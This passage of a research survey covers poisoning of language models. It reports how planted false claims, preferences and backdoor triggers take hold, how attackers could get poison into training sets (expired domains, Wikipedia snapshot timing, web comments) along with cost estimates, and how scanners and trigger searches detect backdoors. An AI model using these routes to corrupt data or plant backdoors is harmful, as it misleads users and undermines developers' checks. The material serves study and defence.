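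The models did more than repeat a memorised phrase. Early in the update, they could justify the false answers in fluent, plausible prose, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons (it has two). Poisoning facts in English also made correct answers less common when the researchers asked about those facts in Russian, but the models then tended to give unclear answers rather than the planted ones.

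Some of this may be a side effect of a very unnatural update. The models' scores on a commonsense reasoning test fell sharply, much further than after a similar update without poison. Late in training, their explanations broke down into repeated fragments, though they still gave the false answers. A developer would probably notice these problems. A real update would also surround the false statements with ordinary text, which might prevent the breakdown.

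### A planted preference, by model size and poison rate

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* mixed poison into ordinary web text to make models favour one of two rival companies, using the pairs Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company for qualities such as reliability, safety and low cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

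The researchers pretrained models of five sizes from scratch, then post-trained them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. To test each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to an answer favouring the chosen company with the likelihood it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model favoured the chosen company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, averaged over the three pairs.

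| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
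| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the effect of the lowest poison rate grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This may not mean that larger models were easier to sway, because they also received more poison. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a rate of 0.001% the smallest had about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000.

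The amount of poison explains these results at least as well as model size does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and the effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% received about 600,000, slightly more than the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001%, and shifted by 16.0 points, compared with 11.2 for the larger model. At the highest poisoning rate, the effect was close to 20 points at every model size, so it may have reached a ceiling.

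After post-training, little of the preference was left in the two largest models, and the poison rate no longer made a consistent difference. The 709-million-parameter model showed a smaller effect at 0.1% than at 0.01%, so differences of a point or two in these results are probably noise. The table covers poisoned texts laid out as chats between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which made the texts look more like ordinary web writing, pretrained models shifted almost as much as before, but the effect disappeared in the largest model after post-training.

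These are well-known companies with plenty of honest text about them, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two obscure ones. It also measured a shift in likelihoods, which doesn't necessarily change what the model writes.

### How often a claim must appear before a model learns it

A false claim may not take hold if it appears too rarely, even when no honest text contradicts it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model learns almost nothing about a fact that appears below a minimum frequency.

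Researchers created biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them into web text. They trained models on the mixture and tested how many of these details each model could complete correctly. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when biographies made up 25% or less of its training text. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of its training text, and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

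These percentages cover hundreds of thousands of people. For the smaller model, each biography had to make up only a little under one millionth of the training text.

The researchers kept the share of biographies at 20% and extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens. The model still scored close to zero, although it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. The number of exposures alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns a fact.

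Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model's capacity as a limited budget. Suppose a model has capacity M, measured in bits of information, and its error on web text follows the usual power law:

web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

Here C, A and α are constants. Spending one more bit on web text lowers this loss by about

α × A / M^(α+1)

Spending that bit on a fact that makes up a fraction f of the training data lowers the overall loss by f. An ideal learner therefore stores the fact only if

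f > α × A / M^(α+1)

A fact is worth storing only if f is above this threshold. Otherwise, the model does better by using its capacity for general patterns in web text, however many times the fact appears in training. A small increase in frequency can therefore take a model from storing almost none of a set of facts to storing most of them.

The threshold frequency for learning a fact falls as models grow. From their fit for web text, the researchers predicted that it would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28, and in experiments they measured a power of 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of released models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, larger models could similarly answer questions about less popular subjects. The researchers used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as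 a rough guide to how often it appears in training text.

The threshold applies to each fact separately. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues removed almost half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies still made up the same share of the training text. The model then learned about 40% of all the facts, up from nearly zero. An attacker who spreads a limited amount of text over many false claims may therefore teach the model none of them. The model may also learn nothing from an honest encyclopedia that covers many obscure subjects once each.

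The honest facts about an obscure subject may not appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn them. A false claim that does appear often enough then has no stored knowledge to overturn. A larger model might have learned the honest facts, but it can also learn a false claim from fewer repetitions. The theory doesn't show which of these effects matters more, because it assumes that the facts don't contradict each other.

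The threshold is a frequency, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. The two findings are compatible if training data grows in proportion to model size, M. The frequency of a claim repeated a fixed number of times then falls as 1/M, while the threshold falls slightly faster, as 1/M^1.15. So a claim that is frequent enough for a small model should remain frequent enough for a larger one.

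If the training data grows while the model stays the same size, the claim becomes rarer but the threshold does not change. Adding enough text on any subject could therefore push the claim's frequency below the threshold. Souly and colleagues saw little sign of this effect when they varied the data fourfold at a fixed model size, but their poison may already have been well above the threshold. The theory also concerns facts rather than triggers, and it describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, which many real models have not.

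### Why larger models lose one kind of poison and keep another

Larger models mostly lost the planted preference after post-training, while the agentic backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was much stronger in larger models. The amount of poison can't explain the difference, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount, and the larger models in the preference experiment received more poison but still kept less of the preference. How successes were counted doesn't explain it either, since the backdoor's success rate on a single attempt also rose steeply with model size.

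A more likely reason is that post-training affects the two regions differently. Ordinary chat examples resemble a question about which car to buy, so training on them can change how the model answers such questions. It has less effect on requests containing the trigger, which those examples don't resemble. If larger models also separate regions more sharply, as Jagielski and colleagues suggested for classifiers, clean post-training would affect the trigger's region even less.

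The amount of honest text may also matter. A larger model learns more from the many pages about Boeing and Airbus, and post-training might make it more likely to use that knowledge. There was probably little honest text to suggest a different command for the trigger. The planted behaviours also differ in kind, since one is a slight preference between two plausible answers and the other is a fixed command that the model either writes or doesn't.

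The two sets of models overlap in size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and their post-training differed, so size may not be the cause of the disagreement. The most direct test would be to plant both kinds of poison in the same models, but neither group did this.

### Ratings on an obscure subject

Users' ratings can also teach a model a false claim. Some companies periodically train their chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give answers. On a popular subject, a malicious user's votes would be among many, but on an obscure subject they might be the only ones.

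*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by a user who could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers. The attacker's prompts sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, which the attacker then approved. The researchers simulated these ratings, mixed them with ordinary ones, and trained a 7-billion-parameter open model on the combined data.

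In the first test, the false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings, a poison rate of 10%. The ordinary ratings came from a general dataset that is unlikely to mention wags, so the attacker's local share was probably 100%. After training, the model chose a false statement about wags over a true one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before.

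The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, of which up to 40% were poisoned, the model went back to what it had said before training. It repeated the false claim only with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, and then in just 16% of answers. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves, 200 examples were enough to make the model repeat the claim in 93% of answers in its own words. The attack is therefore limited mainly by what an attacker can do through ratings, since training on ratings can teach a model new facts if someone else controls the answers being rated.

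Hillel and colleagues found it easier to make the model write code that skips a standard security check. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, it did so in 60% of its free answers. They suggest that the model already knew how to write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more common, whereas ratings about the wag had to displace the model's existing answer that no such animal exists.

They also varied the amount of ordinary data in a test with a false report about the stock market. A hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false report 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poison. As with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The high rate without poison shows that the model had little firm knowledge on the question.

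Most of the results come from a training method called KTO, which uses separate approvals and disapprovals. The results were much weaker with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Its figures for the wag were only 11% in the forced choice and 5% in free answers, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. They did not test a commercial chatbot, whose owner might limit how many ratings one user can contribute.

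### Claims looked up at answer time

In all these experiments, researchers trained the models on the poison, so the false claims or preferences were in the parameters. The public incidents that have drawn the most attention instead involve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many chatbots now use. Before the chatbot answers, its software searches the web and adds passages from a few of the pages it finds to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them.

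The share of poisoned text matters here too, but only the share among the few passages that the search returns. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five false texts per targeted question in a collection of millions of texts, and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Once five false texts rank at the top, a system that reads only a handful of passages will read few honest ones, if any.

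An attacker doesn't have to outrank honest pages if there are none to find. In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd used the term "data voids" for questions with so few reliable sources that whoever publishes on them dominates the search results. They were writing about search engines, and chatbots that use search engines have the same weakness.

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, showed in February 2026 that a single web article could lead AI products to repeat a false claim. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. It ranked Germain first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true, according to the account quoted in Schneier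 on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches on the subject, so there was no competition for the top result. The test isn't evidence of poisoned training data, despite the title of the Schneier on Security post. A search engine can find a new page in hours, but companies don't usually retrain and release a large model within a day of a page appearing.

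Press coverage later filled the void. In a comment on the same post, a reader quoted Grok, xAI's chatbot, describing Germain's article as a deliberate fake and referring to the press coverage of it. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect once honest pages on the subject exist. Most false claims about obscure subjects don't get that much coverage.

Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, Southern reported in June (*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, 2026). Southern also cited a Cornell Tech paper on why such a ban is hard to enforce at the source. In October, an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about people who publish lists of recommendations to appear in AI answers. Mueller replied that the company's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics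 (Schwartz, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, 2026).

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

It is harder to establish whether anyone has done this on a large scale for political ends. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard saw the result as a sign of "LLM grooming", in which a government floods the web with false stories so that they end up in training data or in the search results that chatbots use.

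Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal in October 2025. The researchers, based mainly at the universities of Manchester and Bern, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to a Pravda site in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

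The two audits used different prompts and scoring rules. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much each choice mattered. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim.

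The choice of subjects explains only part of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, five concerned narrow claims that only Pravda sites had made, and three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those would have been 13%, well short of 33%. Most of the gap must come from the wording of the prompts, the scoring, or the chatbots and dates tested.

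Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers that remained to data voids. All 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions rather than the three about well-known claims. If grooming had worked, they argue, such links would have appeared across all kinds of questions. They also doubt that the chatbots were making things up, because different chatbots gave the same false answers and none of the links was invented.

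The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues shows where false answers occur, but it is weaker at ruling out a deliberate campaign. Attempts to influence a model, whether through search or training, should succeed first where honest text is scarce, so successful grooming would also produce false answers only on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular little-documented subjects. They think it unlikely in this case because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes on everything will also cover many little-documented subjects without targeting them.

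The sample also had only 13 questions, each accounting for 32 answers, so one unusual question could noticeably change the overall rate. Results varied by chatbot, with Gemini supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers and Copilot producing nearly all the links to Pravda sites.

Neither audit shows that Pravda's claims have got into a model's parameters. A link to a particular page suggests that the chatbot found it by searching, but an answer without a link could come from either search or training. To tell which, researchers could turn off web search and ask models trained before and after the stories appeared the same narrow questions. If only the later models repeated the claims, that would suggest they learned them in training, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had meant to influence the models.

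## What it costs to get poisoned data into a training set

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outside attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer's software collects and keeps it. Suppose m poisoned examples must end up in the training set, each planted example has a probability p of getting there, and planting one costs c. Then, on average,

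cost = (m / p) × c

The ratio m/p is the number of attempts. An attacker who needs 100 examples, with a 10% chance of success and a price of one cent for each attempt, makes 1,000 attempts and pays $10. The earlier sections dealt mainly with m. The value of p depends on how developers collect and filter their data, and c depends on the attacker's route.

### Expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, observed that researchers had assumed in hundreds of papers that an attacker could alter a training set, but had not asked how. They examined ten large image collections. Collections such as LAION-400M list web addresses with captions instead of including the pictures, because distributing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from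 the original sites. Some of those sites have since closed, and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a domain controls which pictures later downloaders receive from it, but cannot change the captions.

At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of each collection cost at most about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures at roughly 0.15 cents each. The probability p is close to 1 for developers who download the pictures after the purchase without checking them, and zero for those who already have a copy. To find out how many people still download these collections, the researchers bought six domains from each list and logged the requests, without sending any pictures in reply. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

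Older lists contain more expired domains, which accounted for 6.5% of the pictures in a list from 2010 but only 0.3% of those in the largest LAION list, from 2022. New lists are exposed too, because domains can expire while a list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pictures with that word in the caption from their own copy of LAION-400M and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They then trained a network that matches pictures to text on the altered copy. For six of the ten labels, the model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label. Each attack used 0.00025% of the collection, and the domains for all ten would have cost at most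 $1,000 in total. Each attack targeted a single picture, so there were probably few honest examples close to it.

They found no sign that anyone had used this method maliciously. In the two collections they searched, only one domain had a new owner and now returned different pictures, and that owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots rather than the live site, and a snapshot preserves whatever text an article contained when it was copied. The copying follows a regular schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before it.

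Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. They based this on the snapshot schedule and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undo changes, and made no edits themselves. They don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of all articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders.

Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the moment of copying is easier to predict. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Precise timing would hardly have mattered in the Scots edition, where errors stayed in place for years.

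### What dataset keepers have changed

The keeper of a list of pictures can protect it by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. The downloader then discards pictures that don't match their hashes. When Carlini and colleagues warned the keepers of ten lists, only two of the lists had hashes, and few of the tools for downloading those two checked them. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Six more lists have since added hashes.

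Checking pictures against a hash protects against tampering, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer who enforced the check would lose two thirds of the data. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional, and three large collections released after the warning had no hashes.

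For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. A one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Both measures would give less protection to rarely edited articles and to languages with few moderators, where a false statement can outlast the delay.

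### Comments on other people's pages

Most training text for language models comes from general web crawls, where an attacker can't tell in advance which pages a developer will use. In July 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduced HALFLIFE, a method that estimates p in this setting by multiplying the chances of passing each stage between the web page and the training set. The paper applied the method to comments that an attacker leaves on other people's pages.

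| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as a source of training text. To get the second, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the software that strips out menus and other clutter and keeps the text.

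The last three rows use the filters behind Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. The rule-based filters reject pages for features such as unusual length or heavy repetition. The English filter keeps only pages that a language detector rates as at least 65% likely to be English, and a trained classifier then scores their quality. Only 5.5% of the pages that reached these filters passed all three. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

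These filters judge whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. Having a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival.

To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need about

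250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Most of these attempts would fail at once because about 97% of pages have no comments, which costs very little to check. Only about 6,500 attempts would involve posting anything. Writing 6,500 comments would cost about $16 at a quarter of a cent each, the price of the AI-written vaccine articles described earlier. Getting them past spam filters and moderators would presumably cost more, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

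### How far to trust the 0.13%

The estimate is probably too high for an attacker who doesn't open accounts. In a larger scan, the same researchers found comment systems on 372,883 pages, but only 23% of these let visitors post without an account. If that share applies to the 3.4%, p falls to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents into the training set takes more than 800,000 attempts. Saved pages also don't show whether a site blocks automated posts or a moderator would have deleted the comment, and the researchers posted only to their own test sites. AI companies may use different crawlers and filters, which could raise or lower p.

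Souly and colleagues' 250 documents are also not quite comparable to comments because they averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments, or more than six million attempts. No one has tested whether the amount of text or the number of documents matters.

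Poisoned text does reach training sets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run on the web. Some are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and one is a service that supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

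Zhang and colleagues then ran the tools' output through several public filtering pipelines. About two thirds of the code samples from the poisoning service contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a standard pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%. The researchers conclude that the filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

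These rates are much higher than the 5.5% for pages with comments, partly because the pipelines and the material differ. The attacker also controls the whole document here, whereas a comment is lost whenever the filters reject its page.

### Advertisements and rewriting

HALFLIFE found that attackers can't poison training data by buying advertisements, even though advertisements can put a buyer's words on thousands of other people's pages. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. None of the slots contained a text advertisement, and about 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and the little text outside the frames came from the advertising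 platforms. Because p is zero for this route, no budget is large enough to make it work. The test covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. The same researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase more than 1,100 pages, each containing one of four kinds of poison.

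| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | the trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | the word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but without the trigger they no longer teach the model a hidden backdoor. A claim in ordinary prose is harder to remove, because a good paraphrase preserves its meaning. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, getting 250 documents with a planted claim into the training set would take about 290,000 attempts instead of 190,000. For gibberish, it would take about 16 million. Rewriting therefore defends well against poison that depends on exact strings but poorly against false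 claims, including those about little-documented subjects.

### How the cost grows with the training set

The number of poisoned examples needed, m, grows differently for each kind of attack. The table is for a training set of one billion examples and uses the HALFLIFE figure for p throughout.

| Target | Poisoned examples needed | Worked case | Attempts at p = 0.13% | Needed if the training set grows tenfold |
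|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty region, such as an unused trigger | roughly constant | 250 | 190,000 | 250 |
| Populated topic | proportional to honest examples of the topic | 2% of 1 million = 20,000 | 15 million | 200,000 |
| The whole model | proportional to the whole training set | 5% of 1 billion = 50 million | 38 billion | 500 million |

The 2% in the second row is the average that Shan and colleagues measured for image generators, so combining it with a survival rate for text comments gives only a rough idea of scale. The tenfold increase in that row assumes the topic keeps its share of the data. If the new data were all about other topics, 20,000 would still be enough.

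For the whole model, a result in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) supports a figure of this size. It constructs a case in which poisoning slightly more than ε/2 of the data forces any learner that minimises its training errors to have an overall error rate of at least ε. Forcing an error rate of 10% then takes a little over 5% of the data, whatever the size of the training set. The power law of Halder and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for language models. If the damage is Δ = C × εᵃ, a chosen level of damage requires a poison rate of

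ε = (Δ / C)^(1/a)

so m = εN grows in proportion to N. This holds only while C and a stay the same. In their experiments both changed with model size, so the cost of damaging a larger model trained on more data need not rise in exact proportion.

Attackers could hardly add enough poison through comments to degrade a model's general performance, however much they spent. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, only about 3% of the final documents could contain a poisoned comment, and most of the text in those documents would still be honest.

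Making the examples can also take a lot of computing time. Each Nightshade picture took an average of 94 seconds on one graphics card, so 20,000 would take about three weeks. Shan and colleagues tried to keep m small partly because they expected crawlers to miss many of the poisoned pictures. But one attacker doesn't have to make all the pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Volunteers don't need to agree on a target either, because attacks on enough different concepts together damage the whole model, as in the 250-concept attack on SDXL.

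### What changes when the subject is obscure

A little-documented subject lies between the first two rows of the table. The attacker has to outweigh h honest examples and also supply enough examples for the model to learn anything at all. A rough way to combine the two requirements is

m ≈ the larger of m₀ and r × h

where m₀ is the minimum for an empty region and r is the number of poisoned examples needed per honest one. With m₀ = 250 and r = 0.02, the honest examples begin to raise the cost only when there are more than 12,500 of them. A subject with 20 honest pages would cost no more to attack than one with none. The two constants come from different kinds of model and no experiment has tested the combination, so the 12,500 is only an illustration.

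Obscure subjects may also be easier to poison because the attacker can publish the only pages about them. On a common topic, the attacker has to place text on many established sites or compete with them. An attacker who owns the site doesn't have to worry about someone else refusing or deleting the text, and controls the whole document that filters are applied to. A crawler still has to find the pages, and nobody has measured how often that happens for new sites on obscure subjects.

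Filters may remove much of the text on subjects where honest data is scarce, whether it is honest or poisoned. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that widely used rule-based filters, at their usual settings, discarded a substantial amount of high-quality technical text. An English filter will remove most pages in a small language, so poison in that language reaches only models whose developers deliberately collect text in it.

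If filters keep a fraction s of the honest pages and a fraction t of the poisoned ones, the local share becomes

t × m / (t × m + s × h)

Suppose there are 100 poisoned pages and 20 honest ones. If 5% of each survive, five poisoned pages and one honest page remain. The poisoned share is still 83%, but five pages may be too few to teach the model anything. If half of the poisoned pages survive but only 5% of the honest ones, 50 poisoned pages and one honest page remain, and the poisoned share rises to 98%. The results for faulty code suggest that poison can survive at least as often as honest material, but no one has compared the two rates on an obscure subject.

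Removing duplicates can also either hinder or help an attacker. It stops them from gaining anything by posting the same page many times. But if most of the honest pages on a subject are copies of one encyclopedia article, it reduces those copies to a single example.

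## How hard the poison is to detect

If poison gets past the filters, a developer can still look for it in the training data or in the finished model. Fendley and colleagues measure how detectable it is in each separately, because poisoned data can look normal while the model trained on it is obviously faulty, or the reverse. People who download a model usually don't have its training data, so they can test only the model.

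### Random tests of the finished model

Suppose a poisoned region makes up a share p of the prompts from which testers draw at random. The chance that k tests hit the region at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

To have a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/p random prompts, where p is the share of all prompts that fall in the poisoned region. If that region makes up one prompt in a million, the tester needs about three million prompts, or six million if the behaviour appears on only half of the region's prompts. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would give about 1,000 answers a day in the same region.

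Even when a test triggers the poisoned output, the tester can recognise the error only by knowing the right answer. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a wrong date in the history of a small village looks as plausible as the right one. A tester who tries to check the date may find only the attacker's pages.

If nobody else types the trigger, p is practically zero. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt that starts with a certain two-word phrase. Its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

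### Searching for the trigger

Testers can also try to guess the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

The simplest method for finding the trigger worked best. The researchers pooled about 24,000 random tokens with the real trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More elaborate methods, which use the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one and instead produced strings that defeat a model's refusals in general.

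A real tester doesn't know the trigger, so they can't add it to the pool of tokens to test. Even for a one-token trigger, this search takes about 3.6 million runs. A two-token trigger drawn from the same pool would require testing 576 million ordered pairs, which would take more than 86 billion runs. The search can also produce false leads. In one model, 97% of the random tokens set off the unwanted behaviour, so the real trigger's high rank was not informative.

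One of the attacks made models write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, so there was no trigger phrase to find. Depending on the model, it succeeded in 55% to 100% of answers. A few questions about the person would expose it, but Hughes and colleagues point out that a tester has no reason to ask them without already suspecting that target. Testers could ask about every person on a list of famous people, but they could hardly ask about everyone.

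Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for odd scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10 points. But they measured the shift against a clean model trained in the same way, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have.

### Getting the poison back out of the model

Memorisation, which makes rare poison effective, can also expose it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models often produced whole poisoned examples from their fine-tuning data, including the trigger. Their scanner samples 510 such outputs, finds strings that recur in them, and tries those strings on the model. It looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt,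 its output becomes less random, and its output differs sharply from usual.

A string can often set off a backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. This makes the backdoor easier to find than if it responded only to the exact trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. On a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be only one of several defences.

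The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, where poison can be a large part of a small dataset. When the poison is a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions in pretraining, the model may memorise less of it for the scanner to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

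Their own method compares the suspect model with a copy that never learned the backdoor. To make the copy, they train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly miss the poisoned region, so the copy learns everything except the planted behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the largest differences. The models also differ on prompts merely related to the trigger, so a tester doesn't have to find the trigger itself.

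The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, using a score that equals 1 when the groups most related to the backdoor fill the top ten places. Across eight backdoored models, the version of the method that compares only the direction of the internal numbers scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That assumption is less certain for a truly obscure subject. A model with honest specialist knowledge might also differ from its copy on prompts about that speciality.

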